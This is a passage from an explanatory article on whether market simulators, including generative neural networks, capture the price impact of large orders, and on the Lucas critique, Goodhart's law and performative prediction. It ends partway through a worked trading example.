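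Balch and colleagues used ABIDES for their agent-based market. ABIDES is an open-source program in which software traders communicate with a simulated exchange through messages. Each of the 100 traders bought or sold at random, estimated the share's value from noisy signals, and asked for a price that would give it a certain gain. They ran every simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without, so the order caused every difference between the two runs. After the large order, the price settled at a new level, partly because the traders who took the other side now held different numbers of shares, which changed what they would pay for another share.

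This gives an exact comparison within the model. But the researchers assumed the link between holdings and valuations, and *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) calls agent-based models notoriously hard to calibrate. Traders with fixed rules also cannot learn to anticipate a strategy, however often it trades.

Generative models learn to predict the next order message, much as a language model predicts the next word. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained networks of up to a billion parameters to predict individual orders from earlier orders and the state of the order book. A simulated clearing house matches the predicted orders with the user's own, and the updated book feeds into the next prediction. MarS therefore assumes the market will respond to the user's order as it responded to similar orders in the past.

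A second network in MarS generates several versions of the next minute of trading, and the software keeps the one that best fits a scenario the user requested, such as a jump in price. That selection could offset the market's reaction to the user's own orders. *M3* (2026) also generates orders one at a time and runs them through a matching engine, and its developers offer it as a way to estimate the impact of metaorders.

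### How five neural networks responded to a metaorder

LOB-Bench tests generative models mainly by comparing distributions. For instance, it checks whether the gap between the best bid and offer varies in the generated data as it does in real data. It also compares the average price change up to 200 events after a single order. Nagy and colleagues found that errors grew as the models generated longer sequences. A metaorder is a harder test because its child orders are spread over tens of thousands of messages.

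Nigmatulin and colleagues designed their benchmark for metaorders and used it to test eight simpler simulators and five neural networks. The networks were trained on messages about eight large US companies' shares between 2022 and 2025, and the tests used data from January 2026.

Each test began with a stretch of real messages. The network then generated further messages while the researchers inserted 100 market orders at regular intervals. Each order had the median size for that share, and together they made up 10 per cent of the market orders in the period. For the chipmaker AMD, each order was for about 20 shares, with about 400 generated messages between orders. The researchers ran the test 1,024 times with buy orders and 1,024 times with sell orders, then took half the difference between the buying and selling results to cancel any drift common to both.

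They also ran a blind version of every test, in which the simulated exchange filled the inserted orders as before but the network received messages and order books that omitted them. The inserted orders could therefore move the price only by using up the best offers or bids. The extra price movement in the ordinary run was the network's reaction to the orders.

The network reacted to the orders in all 25 combinations of network and share. The orders' impact was at least 3.4 times as large when the network could see them as when it could not, and more than 10 times as large in 16 of the 25 combinations. To check the method, the researchers analysed 500 data sets that contained no impact and found none in any of them.

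| Share | Exponent on order size | Amplitude (Y) | Visible impact divided by blind impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 2.2–8.6 | 5–26 |
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 3.1–8.8 | 9–18 |
| Google | 0.73–1.21 | 1.7–12.6 | 3–26 |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 7–19 | 8–23 |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 12–50 | 13–38 |
| Real markets | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | – |

With the networks' exponents, an order four times as large would move the price 2.4 to 5.4 times as far, compared with twice as far under the square-root law. The networks' lowest amplitude (the constant Y in that law) is 1.7, more than three times the usual figure and twice the 0.84 that Sato and Kanazawa found in Tokyo. On AMD, a metaorder of about 2,000 shares moved the simulated price by 17 to 70 basis points, depending on the network, and by at most 11 in the simpler simulators.

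The high exponents are the least certain of the failures. If AMD's share price typically ranged over at least 3 per cent in a day, the reported figures imply that the metaorder was less than 0.1 per cent of the day's trading. Bucci and colleagues found that the impact of real orders this small is nearly proportional to their size, which corresponds to an exponent near 1. The amplitude is harder to explain by order size, because proportional impact falls below the square-root curve as orders get smaller.

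Another test measured impact after the trading stopped. The researchers inserted 10 orders, then let the network continue for ten times as long as those orders had taken. Real impact falls to about half its peak over such a period. On AMD, the simulated impact grew by a further 15 to 36 per cent in four of the five networks. In the fifth, it fell to 88 per cent of its peak, but the researchers did not count this as recovery because that network's price also drifted by 127 ticks (the smallest price steps) without any inserted orders.

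The set-up made recovery hard to see. In two replays whose formulas made impact fade, impact still ended at 81 and 89 per cent of its peak, because much of the fading took place between the inserted orders. That fading does not explain why the price kept moving in the metaorder's direction after the metaorder had ended.

Some of the statistical models instead produced too little impact. On AMD, the models that did not react to the queues showed no measurable impact law, and a queue-reactive model had an amplitude of only 0.09.

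The benchmark covers one trading rate, one month and one exchange, and it inserts only market orders. It did not test the MarS network. According to Nigmatulin and colleagues, the MarS paper reported a response shaped like a square root, but its experiment did not separate the mechanical effect from the network's reaction.

### Why realistic order flow was not enough

A simulator can produce realistic order flow without reacting realistically to a new trader. Historical replay is the clearest example, because its messages are real but it showed no impact law on any of the five shares. Networks with similar order flow could also react very differently. The three with the shortest memory had similar LOB-Bench scores on AMD, but their amplitudes were 2.2, 7.7 and 8.6. Across all the models, a better score on one LOB-Bench measure tended to go with a more accurate exponent on Google's shares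 and a less accurate one on Microsoft's.

Training adjusts a network to predict the next message in real sequences. It never compares the market with and without a particular order. Small errors in each prediction also affect the next, and over 40,000 messages they can add up to a large error in the price.

Nigmatulin and colleagues think that the networks generated too few new sell orders to refill the book and hold the price back during a run of purchases, and they tentatively attribute this to the networks' short memory. Three of the networks had windows of 500 messages, which on AMD would hold only one or two of the inserted orders. The two networks with windows of 4,000 messages also failed, but even those windows cover only a tenth of an AMD metaorder, so the explanation remains untested.

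Electronic Arts was the only one of the five companies missing from the training data. Its exponents were similar to Nvidia's, but its amplitudes ranged from 12 to 50, compared with 1.7 to 19 for the other four companies. The networks' impact still grew regularly with order size, but its size was even less realistic. The measurement method probably does not explain the difference, because the replay that shifts prices permanently had an amplitude of about 1.4 on Electronic Arts and 1.5 on AMD. One company is little evidence about unfamiliar shares in general, but the result is a warning for a fund that wants to simulate a market for which it has no data.

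### The reasons behind recorded orders

A more basic difficulty is that traders had reasons for the orders in the historical record. Many purchases belong to a metaorder whose owner will keep buying, and some come from traders who expect good news. In both cases the price tends to rise afterwards, and part of the rise would have happened without that purchase. The average price change after a recorded order therefore combines two things:

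average change after recorded orders = effect of the orders + change that would have happened anyway

Economists call it an identification problem when a trade's effect on the price is hard to separate from the effects of the conditions that led to it. Suppose prices rise by 30 basis points after large purchases, of which 10 come from the purchases and 20 from news the buyers expected. A model trained on these records will correctly predict a rise of 30 basis points after such a purchase. But a fund that buys for an unrelated reason, such as investing new deposits, will raise the price by only 10. The error can also go the other way if traders place large orders only when many shares are on offer, because the recorded costs will then be lower than the cost of the same order at a random moment.

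More records of the same kind do not help, because the two parts always appear together in them. This may be another cause of the benchmark's results. If the networks generated the further buying that usually follows such orders in the data, that buying would increase the amplitude and keep pushing the price up after the inserted orders stopped. Nigmatulin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

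Maitrier and colleagues found that randomly regrouped orders follow the same square-root law, which suggests that traders' individual motives matter little for the shape of average impact. But each of those orders came from a trader with a reason to place it, so the finding does not show how large the error is.

Comparing simulator runs with and without an order does not reliably measure the order's effect either. If a network has learned to predict an effect of 30 basis points when the true effect is 10, the difference between the two runs will contain the same error.

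*Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) starts from a real or simulated queue of orders during a metaorder and reconstructs how the queue might have looked without it. This gives a range of possible impacts for that metaorder. But the reconstruction assumes a statistical model of how other orders arrive and respond, so it cannot test that model.

### Building the reaction into the simulator

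Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) specified the market's reaction themselves in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*. Their queue-reactive simulator describes the order book by two numbers: the gap between the best bid and offer, and the imbalance between the shares waiting at those two prices. It draws the next event according to how often each type of event occurred under the same combination in two years of data. In this basic version, a metaorder's impact grew in proportion to its size, and the price stayed at its peak afterwards.

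To correct this, they added a running total of recent trades:

φ = Σ ε × √V × (1 + age/50)^(−3/2)

The sum covers all past trades. For each one, ε is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, V is its size, and age is the number of seconds since the trade. After a period of net buying, φ is positive, and the simulator multiplies the relative probability of a sale by e^(m × φ), where m sets the strength of the reaction. After net selling, it makes purchases more likely in the same way. The additional trades slow the price move during a metaorder and partly reverse it afterwards.

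Noble and colleagues chose m so that the average price path of a ten-minute metaorder would match a theoretical curve, which falls to 41 per cent of its peak ten minutes after the last order and to 21 per cent after another 40 minutes. The simulator's realistic price path therefore shows that the mechanism can produce such a curve, but it is not evidence that real prices follow it. The curve's peak is also 1 by definition, so it does not determine how many basis points a metaorder should cost. Noble and colleagues suggest that firms calibrate the simulator to their own trading records where they can. That would help to set the size of the cost, but those records have the identification problem too.

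Simulating the market's reaction, even approximately, can change which strategy looks best. Noble and colleagues gave a simulated strategy a signal that predicted prices. When they left out market impact, its profit kept rising with the number of shares it could hold, but when they included impact, the profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain position size.

The simulator also represents competition for the same trade. In the real data, about a quarter of events came too soon after the previous one to be a reaction to it, since the round trip to the exchange takes roughly 29 microseconds. Some of these events probably came from several firms responding to the same signal. A fast strategy in the simulator therefore misses its trade if another event arrives within the round-trip time.

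Noble and colleagues also estimated the frequencies of events separately for four half-years and found them almost identical, although the pace of trading changed. The frequencies are therefore more likely to be invariant than the recorded orders. However, a simulator that relies on them is accurate only if they also stay the same when a large new strategy enters the market, and their stability over two years does not show that they would.

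### Comparing simulated reactions with real events

In *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling*, Linna, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) tried to validate a network's reactions against real events. Their network takes 512 messages as input and forecasts whether the average price over the next 100 will be higher, lower or about the same. To estimate an order's effect, they added artificial messages to a real sequence and measured how much the forecast changed. They did this for 48 scenarios, such as a market order for half the shares at the best price.

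They then found 9.8 million real events that matched the scenarios. When they ranked the scenarios by the average direction of the price afterwards, the forecasts and the actual outcomes gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The forecast direction was right for 35 of the 36 scenarios with a clear effect.

This is a strong forecasting result, but it does not show that the network can predict the effect of an arbitrary order. The forecasts in this test followed real events, so both the forecasts and the outcomes reflect the original traders' reasons for acting. A network that had only learned which orders tend to come from well-informed buyers could pass the test. In another test, artificial messages changed the forecast in nearly the same way as matching real ones, with a correlation of 0.953. This shows that the artificial messages were realistic inputs, but it compares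 the network's forecasts only with each other.

Linna and colleagues also compared the network with an agent-based simulator, where they could run the market with and without each order, and found a rank correlation of 0.76. Only this test of theirs has a known counterfactual, but the counterfactual comes from another simulated market.

For individual real events, adding the estimated impact to a regression raised the share of variation explained only from 3.75 to 3.78 per cent. The method is therefore much better at ranking types of orders than at predicting the effect of a particular order. Linna and colleagues describe their measure as the impact implied by the model and caution that it is not a proven causal effect. The measure's horizon of 100 messages is also shorter than the gap between two inserted AMD orders in Nigmatulin and colleagues' benchmark, so it does not test a whole metaorder.

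### What would count as validation

Nobody can observe the effect of a single order, but a fund could measure the average effect by executing metaorders at random times and tossing a coin each time to decide whether to buy or sell. The toss is unrelated to the news, so the average price movement in the direction of the trade is the effect of trading. To test a simulator, its designers would have to state in advance how far the price should move, how the movement should grow with order size and how much of it should later disappear.

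Such an experiment is feasible for short metaorders. If each lasted a tenth of a day instead of a whole day, ordinary price movements would shrink from 200 basis points to about 63, and measuring an impact of 10 basis points would take about 160 orders instead of 1,600. Measuring the recovery over several days would take far more orders, because ordinary price movements accumulate while the remaining impact shrinks.

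The orders should include shares, periods and order sizes that the designers did not use for training or calibration. A fund would also have to repeat the experiment after trading its strategy for some months, because the first round would measure the market's reaction before anyone had learned to recognise the strategy. Existing records of metaorders are still useful for ruling out bad simulators without any new trading, such as a network that exaggerates impact tenfold.

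The most practical test would be to train a strategy in a simulator, trade it with real money, and compare the actual costs with the simulated ones. None of the studies cited here did this. Li and colleagues present MarS as a safe place to train strategies, using order execution as their example. Noble and colleagues evaluated their strategies inside their own simulator. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* tested its programs on later days of recorded data, and even there the training was unreliable. In 11 of 100 runs of the standard method, the finished program never traded until the deadline forced it to sell.

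A live trial would also need a comparison strategy trained on a plain replay and traded over the same period. Without one, a profit would not show that the simulated reaction had helped, because the profit could have come from the strategy's forecasts.

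## What does the Lucas critique prove, and when does it matter?

A market simulator can fit past data well and still fail when a large new strategy enters the market. Robert Lucas made the same argument about economic policy in 1976, when he wrote that a model's good fit to past data does not justify its forecast of what will happen under a new policy rule. His argument does not establish how wrong such a forecast will be, and economists have disagreed about that ever since.

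### Lucas's argument

Government economists of the time summarised an economy in an equation of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, including output and prices, x is what the government does, ε is chance, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, economists put two different future paths of x into the equation and kept θ the same. Lucas objected to keeping θ the same.

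1. People decide how much to spend, invest or charge partly by what they expect the government to do, so their decision rules depend on the policy rule they expect.
2. The estimated numbers in θ summarise those decision rules.
3. A change of policy rule can therefore change θ.

Lucas wrote the last step as θ(λ), where λ stands for the parameters of the policy rule. To compare rules, an economist needs to know how θ varies with λ, but data from a period with one rule give only one point on that curve.

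Lucas based his case on the difference between the true relation before and after a policy change, not on errors in measuring θ. Another century of data under the old policy would give a more precise estimate of θ, but the new policy would then change θ. A longer record does, however, reduce backtest overfitting.

### A gain that disappears

Suppose a country's output, measured in per cent above its normal level, rises one for one with unexpected inflation:

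output = inflation − expected inflation

In one of Lucas's models, each seller sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, sellers mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their own product and produce more.

Suppose people expect inflation of 2 per cent, and actual inflation varies between 0 and 4 per cent. An economist who plots the data will find that they fit the equation output = inflation − 2 perfectly. The equation seems to imply that inflation of 6 per cent would raise output by 4 per cent. If the government tries this, the forecast may be right in the first year, while people still expect 2 per cent. Once they expect 6 per cent, the gain is zero and the data fit a different equation.

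| | People expect 2% | People expect 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Relation in the data | output = inflation − 2 | output = inflation − 6 |
| Output if inflation is 6% | 4% above normal | normal |
| Output if inflation is 2% | normal | 4% below normal |

The government has gained nothing lasting, and going back to 2 per cent would now cause a slump until expectations fell again. Lucas observed that the fitted relations of his day roughly predicted the early phase of the inflation then under way, but not the worsening trade-off that followed.

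The slope of the fitted line is 1 in both columns, and only the intercept changes, from −2 to −6. In this example, the response of output to *unexpected* inflation stays the same, so an economist who had included expected inflation as a separate term could have forecast both columns.

### The same example in a market

A market maker sells shares without knowing who is buying or why. Suppose that in the recorded data a share rises by 10 basis points on average after someone buys it. Market makers who expect this will add 10 basis points to their selling price, so that they do not lose money on the average sale. A buyer's profit in these data is then

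profit = later rise in the price − 10

A fund's news rule picks out company reports after which the share price rises by 30 basis points. Trading costs 10 basis points, so the backtest shows a profit of 20. If market makers come to recognise the fund's orders, they will charge it 30 basis points instead of 10, and the profit will be zero.

| Inflation example | Trading example |
|---|---|
| The central bank's inflation rate | The price rise that follows the fund's purchases |
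| The inflation people expect | The price rise market makers expect after a purchase |
| Output above normal | The fund's profit |
| An intercept of −2, then −6 | A mark-up of 10 basis points, then 30 |
| The response to unexpected inflation | The market makers' practice of charging for the rise they expect |

The two cases differ in how easily anyone can learn the rule. Everybody in a country eventually notices 6 per cent inflation, but orders on an exchange are anonymous. If market makers cannot tell the fund's orders from others, they can only adjust the mark-up they charge every buyer. This adjustment reduces the fund's profit whatever its size, but only a large fund needs to worry about it. A fund that makes 1 per cent of all purchases would raise the average later rise, and therefore the mark-up, from 10 to 10.2 basis points, and its profit would fall from 20 to 19.8. A fund that made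 half of all purchases would raise the mark-up to 20 and lose half its profit.

### What follows from the argument

Lucas worded his conclusion more strongly than his premises allow. He wrote that any change in policy *will* systematically alter the structure of econometric models, but his premises show only that it can. Some relations may not depend on expectations about the policy at all, and others may depend on them so weakly that nobody would notice the change. Estimated relations also change for reasons other than policy, and Lucas himself attributed some of these changes to new technology.

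An economist cannot infer from a model's fit that its relations will stay the same when policy changes. Lucas explained how a model could forecast well and still be useless for comparing policies. The forecasters of his day kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, and they rarely used data from before 1947, even though more data should have made their estimates more precise. A forecaster who keeps correcting the intercept can follow a slowly drifting relation for a few quarters ahead, but those corrections don't help predict where the relation will settle under a different policy rule.

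Lucas also showed that the error can be large. In his example of a tax credit for machinery, firms that expect the credit to lapse hurry to buy, because a machine bought with the credit will be worth more when later buyers have to pay full price. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent, a credit that is frequent but always brief raises the desired stock of machines about seven times as much as a permanent one. A credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one raises it about 4.5 times as much. These figures assume that firms complete their adjustment within a year, and Lucas thought a more realistic delay would probably make the 4.5 figure somewhat smaller.

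Lucas still thought economists could forecast the response to a stable rule that people understood. But the US tax credit of 1962 was new, which made it hard to know what firms had believed about it, so he did not claim to have measured its effect.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Lucas credited earlier economists, including Frank Knight, Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, with most of the argument. The economist Trygve Haavelmo had discussed the same problem in 1944 under the name autonomy, using the example of a car on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure how speed depends on how far the accelerator pedal is pressed and use that relation to drive at any chosen speed, but it will fail as soon as something in the engine changes. Relations that describe the parts of the engine are more autonomous because they hold under more kinds of change.

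Marschak added in 1953 that how much an economist needs to know depends on the decision. If a tax will stay the same, a firm can choose its output from the past relation between output and profit. If the tax is about to change for the first time, the firm also needs to know its costs and its customers' demand. Leonid Hurwicz (1962) built on this by defining a relation as structural only with respect to a particular class of changes. For example, an exchange's matching rules are structural with respect to a new trading strategy but not with respect to a new regulation.

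### Policy changes that people already expect

In Lucas's thought experiment, the government changes its rule once and for all. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, note that Christopher Sims and several other economists found this inconsistent. People who make the best use of what they know would not treat a policy change as impossible beforehand and permanent afterwards. They know that governments change course and assign some probability to it. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that, for this reason, Lucas's critique also applies to the method he and Thomas Sargent proposed as a replacement.

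Sims concluded that most policy decisions are choices of a kind that people have seen before and allow for, rather than new rules. If a central bank raises its interest rate by a quarter of a point more than usual, people have little reason to rethink how the bank behaves, so the old relations should still predict the result.

Leeper and Zha worked out when this is safe. In their model, the money supply follows one of two rules. Under the first, which lasts 30 years on average, it grows by about 3 per cent a year on average. Under the second, which lasts 10 years on average, it grows by about 13 per cent. People know both rules but cannot see which is in force, so they infer it from money growth using Bayes' rule. An unusual run of money growth then has two effects. The direct effect is what would happen if people remained sure that the first rule was in force. The expectations effect is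 what happens because they begin to doubt it, and an economist who relies on the old relations will miss this second effect.

The table shows both effects on output after four years. The unit is one standard deviation of the direct effects that normally occur under the first rule.

| Extra money growth | Direct effect | Expectations effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of a standard deviation a month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
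| Half as much a month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Eight standard deviations a month for 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| As in the first row, but the fast rule lasts only a year on average | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| As in the first row, but with average growth of 6.4% and 9.4% under the two rules | 3.32 | −0.06 |

In the first row, the probability people assign to the slow-growth rule falls from 98 per cent to 4 per cent, and the expectations effect cancels the whole gain in output. The policy in the third row adds the same total shocks in a short burst. People quickly become almost certain that the rule has changed, but they return to their earlier belief when the burst ends, and little of either effect on output remains after four years. Leeper and Zha conclude that a small but persistent change is more dangerous for the old relations than a large but brief one. Their conclusion depends on the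 horizon, because the expectations effects are substantial in the months around the burst.

They call a policy modest if its direct effect is well below two standard deviations, so people have no reason to see it as unusual. The test can raise a false alarm. In the last row, the direct effect is 3.32, but the two rules are so similar that people hardly change their beliefs. The test can also miss a change in beliefs if people were already unsure which rule was in force.

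Leeper and Zha then fitted a model to monthly US data from 1959 to 1998 and found that many policies the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, yet large enough to change its forecasts meaningfully. They had no data on what people believed, so their evidence that these policies are modest is that the policies were statistically unremarkable. Harrison (2014) argues that economists should apply the same check to rational-expectations models, which usually assume a single policy rule that nobody doubts.

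A fund could similarly check whether its orders are within the normal variation of buying and selling in a share. An order that passes will not make others suspect a new strategy, but it will still have the direct effect of market impact. The result for persistent policies is also a warning to the fund, since a strategy that buys a little after every good report for years gives others much more to learn from than one large purchase.

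### Why tests found so little

If the critique matters in practice, estimated relations should change when policy rules do. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) looked through every article that a large citation index listed as citing Lucas's paper, and reported that virtually none contained evidence for the critique. They also cited many studies they considered refutations of it, and illustrated the method with the demand for money in Britain.

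That method tests for a property called super exogeneity. The economist first shows that the process behind a policy variable, such as the interest rate, changed at some date. The economist then checks whether the relation being studied, such as the one between interest rates and the demand for money, changed as well. If the relation did not change, it was invariant to that change in the policy process.

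Some evidence, however, suggested that the Lucas critique matters in practice. Miller and Roberds (1987), in *The Quantitative Significance of the Lucas Critique*, fitted a forecasting model to macroeconomic data and examined two dates at which the policy rule may have changed. After each date, the model's coefficients shifted significantly, and a popular method of using such models to compare policies performed worse.

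Failing to find a shift is informative only if the test would probably have detected a real one. In the inflation example, suppose output also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points a year. If a new policy raises expected inflation from 2 to 3 per cent, the intercept moves by 1 percentage point. An economist would need about 140 years of data on each side of the change to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift. If expected inflation rose from 2 to 6 per cent instead, the economist would need about ten years of data on each side.

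Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, gives a similar explanation for the US data. Estimates suggest that the Federal Reserve changed its behaviour over the preceding decades, yet tests often found that simple statistical models of the economy had remained stable. Rudebusch shows that we would expect both findings if people do look ahead, because the policy changes were modest and the statistical relations were not very sensitive to them.

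Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, ran the super exogeneity test on data from a model economy, where the researcher knows how people make their decisions. In samples of realistic length, the test could not detect that the critique applied. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) gives another reason for the missing evidence. It simulates a change in the Federal Reserve's rule about as large as historical changes, and finds that this alters both the coefficients of a simple model and the variance of its errors. The shift in the coefficients becomes detectable once the test allows for the change in variance.

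Ericsson and Irons were therefore too quick to speak of refutation. But Rudebusch's explanation also supports part of their case, because it means the old relations may be good enough for policy changes no larger than those of recent decades. The evidence is least informative about large and unfamiliar changes, for which a government most needs a forecast.

In markets, journal publication provides a better test because it makes a trading pattern public on a known date. McLean and Pontiff found that returns fell further after publication, which suggests that the critique matters most for strategies that others can read about.

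### Measuring the effect of a rule that nobody has tried

Economists who accept the critique usually build a detailed model of how people make decisions and then change the policy rule inside it, so their results depend on how accurate the model is. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) showed that, under certain assumptions, economists can do without the detailed model and use only measurements of how the economy responds to policy surprises, meaning departures from the central bank's usual behaviour.

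Suppose oil becomes more expensive. The central bank usually responds by raising its interest rate by 1 percentage point this year and keeping it half a point higher next year, and inflation rises by 2 points this year and 1 point next year. What would inflation have been if the bank's rule had always been to ignore oil prices?

We could answer this using two kinds of past surprise. In one, the bank raised its rate by a point for one year, which lowered inflation by 0.3 points that year and 0.1 the next. In the other, it announced a one-point rise for the following year, which lowered inflation by 0.2 points at once and 0.4 a year later. Removing one surprise of the first kind and half of one of the second cancels the bank's usual response exactly. Inflation would then have been 2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.4 points higher this year and 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 points higher next year.

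An older method, which Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, uses only unannounced surprises. It removes one full surprise this year and half of one next year, and gives 2.3 and 1.25 points. The interest rate follows the same path in both calculations, but in the older one people learn of next year's lower rate only when it arrives. Under a real change of rule they would have expected it from the start, so Lucas's critique applies to the older method.

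For a general rule, McKay and Wolf choose the sizes of the surprises, ν, to satisfy

i + Mᵢν = φ × (π + Mₚν)

Here i and π are the paths of the interest rate and inflation after the oil shock, Mᵢ and Mₚ contain the measured effects of each surprise on those paths, and φ is how much the new rule raises the interest rate for each point of inflation. The example above has φ = 0. All the surprises happen at the start, so people expect the new rule to hold throughout.

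The method depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that effects are proportional, so a surprise twice as large has exactly twice the effect, in good times and bad. McKay and Wolf accept that this makes the method unsuitable for changes in the long-run inflation target, so it could not have forecast the move from 2 to 6 per cent in the earlier example. The second is that people respond only to the current interest rate and its expected path, not to the reasons for them. Many standard models share this assumption, but it fails if people use the bank's decisions to infer something the bank knows and they do not.

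The method also needs a separate surprise for every future date at which policy could change, and researchers have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf combined two surprises to match each of five alternative rules as closely as possible after a shock to investment. The match was good for four rules and poor for one that held the interest rate constant. A good match means that the surprises imitate the rule closely, not that the forecast has come true. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, object that when some surprises are announcements about the future, there are more shocks than observed variables, so researchers cannot recover the effect of each shock from the data. The objection is weaker where researchers have measured the surprises separately, such as from the central bank's own records. In lecture slides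 from 2026, Wolf still relies on economic models to fill in the effects that nobody has measured.

A fund could copy this approach with the randomly timed orders described earlier. But the assumption that only the path of orders matters is hard to defend in a market, because other traders care a great deal about why someone is buying. Unlike random purchases, the news rule's purchases contain information about the company, so a market maker who learned to recognise them would respond differently.

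### Why deeper parameters can also change

Many economists took Lucas to mean that models should have microfoundations, with the behaviour of the whole economy derived from the goals and constraints of individual people and firms. They hoped that parameters describing tastes and technology would stay the same when policy changed. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that Lucas and his followers used the critique to promote one kind of microeconomic theory, even though the resulting models are also open to it.

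Lucas's own inflation model shows how hard it is to find parameters that do not change. In that model, the response of output to unexpected inflation is β × τ²/(σ² + τ²). β is how willing sellers are to produce now instead of later. The fraction depends on how much individual prices vary around the general price level (τ²) and how unpredictable that level is (σ²). If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A policy that doubles the standard deviation of the general price level reduces the fraction to one fifth, because sellers learn that a higher price for their product is usually inflation. The slope of 1 that seemed invariant in the earlier example would therefore have changed under a more erratic policy.

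Lucas expected β to be fairly stable. Other parameters that economists treat as fixed seem less likely to be. Many models assume a fixed rate at which firms change their prices, but a firm that reprices once a year when inflation is 2 per cent has good reason to do so more often when it is 6 per cent. Averages over many people can change even if nobody's behaviour does. If half of all households spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and the other half spend 30, the average is 60 cents as long as both groups receive the same amount. A tax cut that gives three quarters of the money to the first group raises the average to 75 cents. A parameter estimated with the wrong model may also reflect something the model leaves out, and change when that does.

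Whether supposedly deep parameters are stable is an empirical question, and *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (2003) points out that economists had done relatively little to test it. Simulations in which artificial people learn new behaviour have the same problem, because the designer still has to fix their goals and how they learn. Uneasy Money suggests that forecasters publish a range of outcomes based on how far the parameters might move, although policymakers may pay less attention to a range.

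### How Goodhart's law differs

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. British officials had tried to manage the economy through measures of the money supply, and the past relation between those measures and other variables then broke down. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

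People often confuse Goodhart's law with the Lucas critique because the inflation example fits both. Goodhart's law describes a result that can have several causes. Lucas described one of them, in which people change their decisions because they expect a different rule.

A statistical relation can disappear without any change in expectations. Suppose that more money always leads to more spending, and that a central bank adjusts the money supply to offset every other influence on spending exactly. Spending then stays constant while the money supply moves, so the data show no relation between the two, even though everyone behaves as before. Lucas's critique can also apply where nobody is targeting a measure. The temporary tax credit changed the relation between taxes and investment because firms expected it to end.

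A fund needs different checks for overfitting and for other traders' reactions to its strategy. If it pays its researchers for high Sharpe ratios in backtests, it will get overfitted strategies, and the ratio will stop being a good measure even if no other trader reacts. Testing on historical data that the backtests didn't use can reveal this, but it can't reveal the higher prices that market makers would charge once they had learned the fund's rule. Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for the wider problem of models that change the data they are meant to predict.

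## Can a strategy be tuned to a world that reacts to it?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his reasoning in *Performative Prediction* (2023), any forecast with enough authority changes what people do, and so changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction in advance. Herbert Simon made the same case for election forecasts that year. Computer scientists have since extended the idea to learned models, including strategies that act on their own predictions.

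### Forecasts that remain correct after publication

Suppose a government agency forecasts next year's wheat price, and farmers plant more when the forecast is high, so the price turns out to be 150 minus half the forecast. If the agency publishes 120, the price will be 90 and the forecast will be wrong. The only correct forecast is 100, which is called a fixed point because it comes true once people have reacted to it.

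Such a forecast exists whenever the outcome lies within a bounded range and depends continuously on the forecast. If both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a graph of the outcome against the forecast starts on or above the diagonal line where the two are equal, and ends on or below it. Because the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

The proof doesn't show where that point is, and there may be several. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, but a forecast that it would survive could have been just as correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

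### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formally defines prediction in which using a model changes the data it predicts. The model's settings are written θ, and the distribution of data that results from using the model is written D(θ). Because this distribution depends on the model, rather than being fixed as ordinary machine learning assumes, "the best model" can mean two different things.

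A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces:

θ_stable minimises the average loss of θ on data from D(θ_stable)

An optimal model has the lowest loss once its own effect on the data counts:

θ_optimal minimises the average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

Under the first definition, the researcher compares models on the same data, while under the second, each model is judged on the data it produces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a different model may do better on the data that the optimal model produces.

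An invented example shows the difference. A trader chooses a size q for a daily trade. The edge, or profit per unit before the cost of risk, is 12 − 2q, because the market reacts to larger orders. Risk costs 2q². The daily profit is therefore

profit = q × (12 − 2q) − 2q²

A backtest on a market that excludes the trader shows an edge of 12 at every trade size q. The trader maximises 12q − 2q², picks a size of 3 and expects to earn 18. In live trading the edge falls to 6, and the profit is zero.

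The natural response is to retrain the strategy on the newest data. Each time, the trader measures the current edge, assumes it is fixed and picks the best size under that assumption, which is a quarter of the edge.

| | Edge the trader assumes | Size chosen | Profit expected | Profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | 12 | 3 | 18 | 0 |
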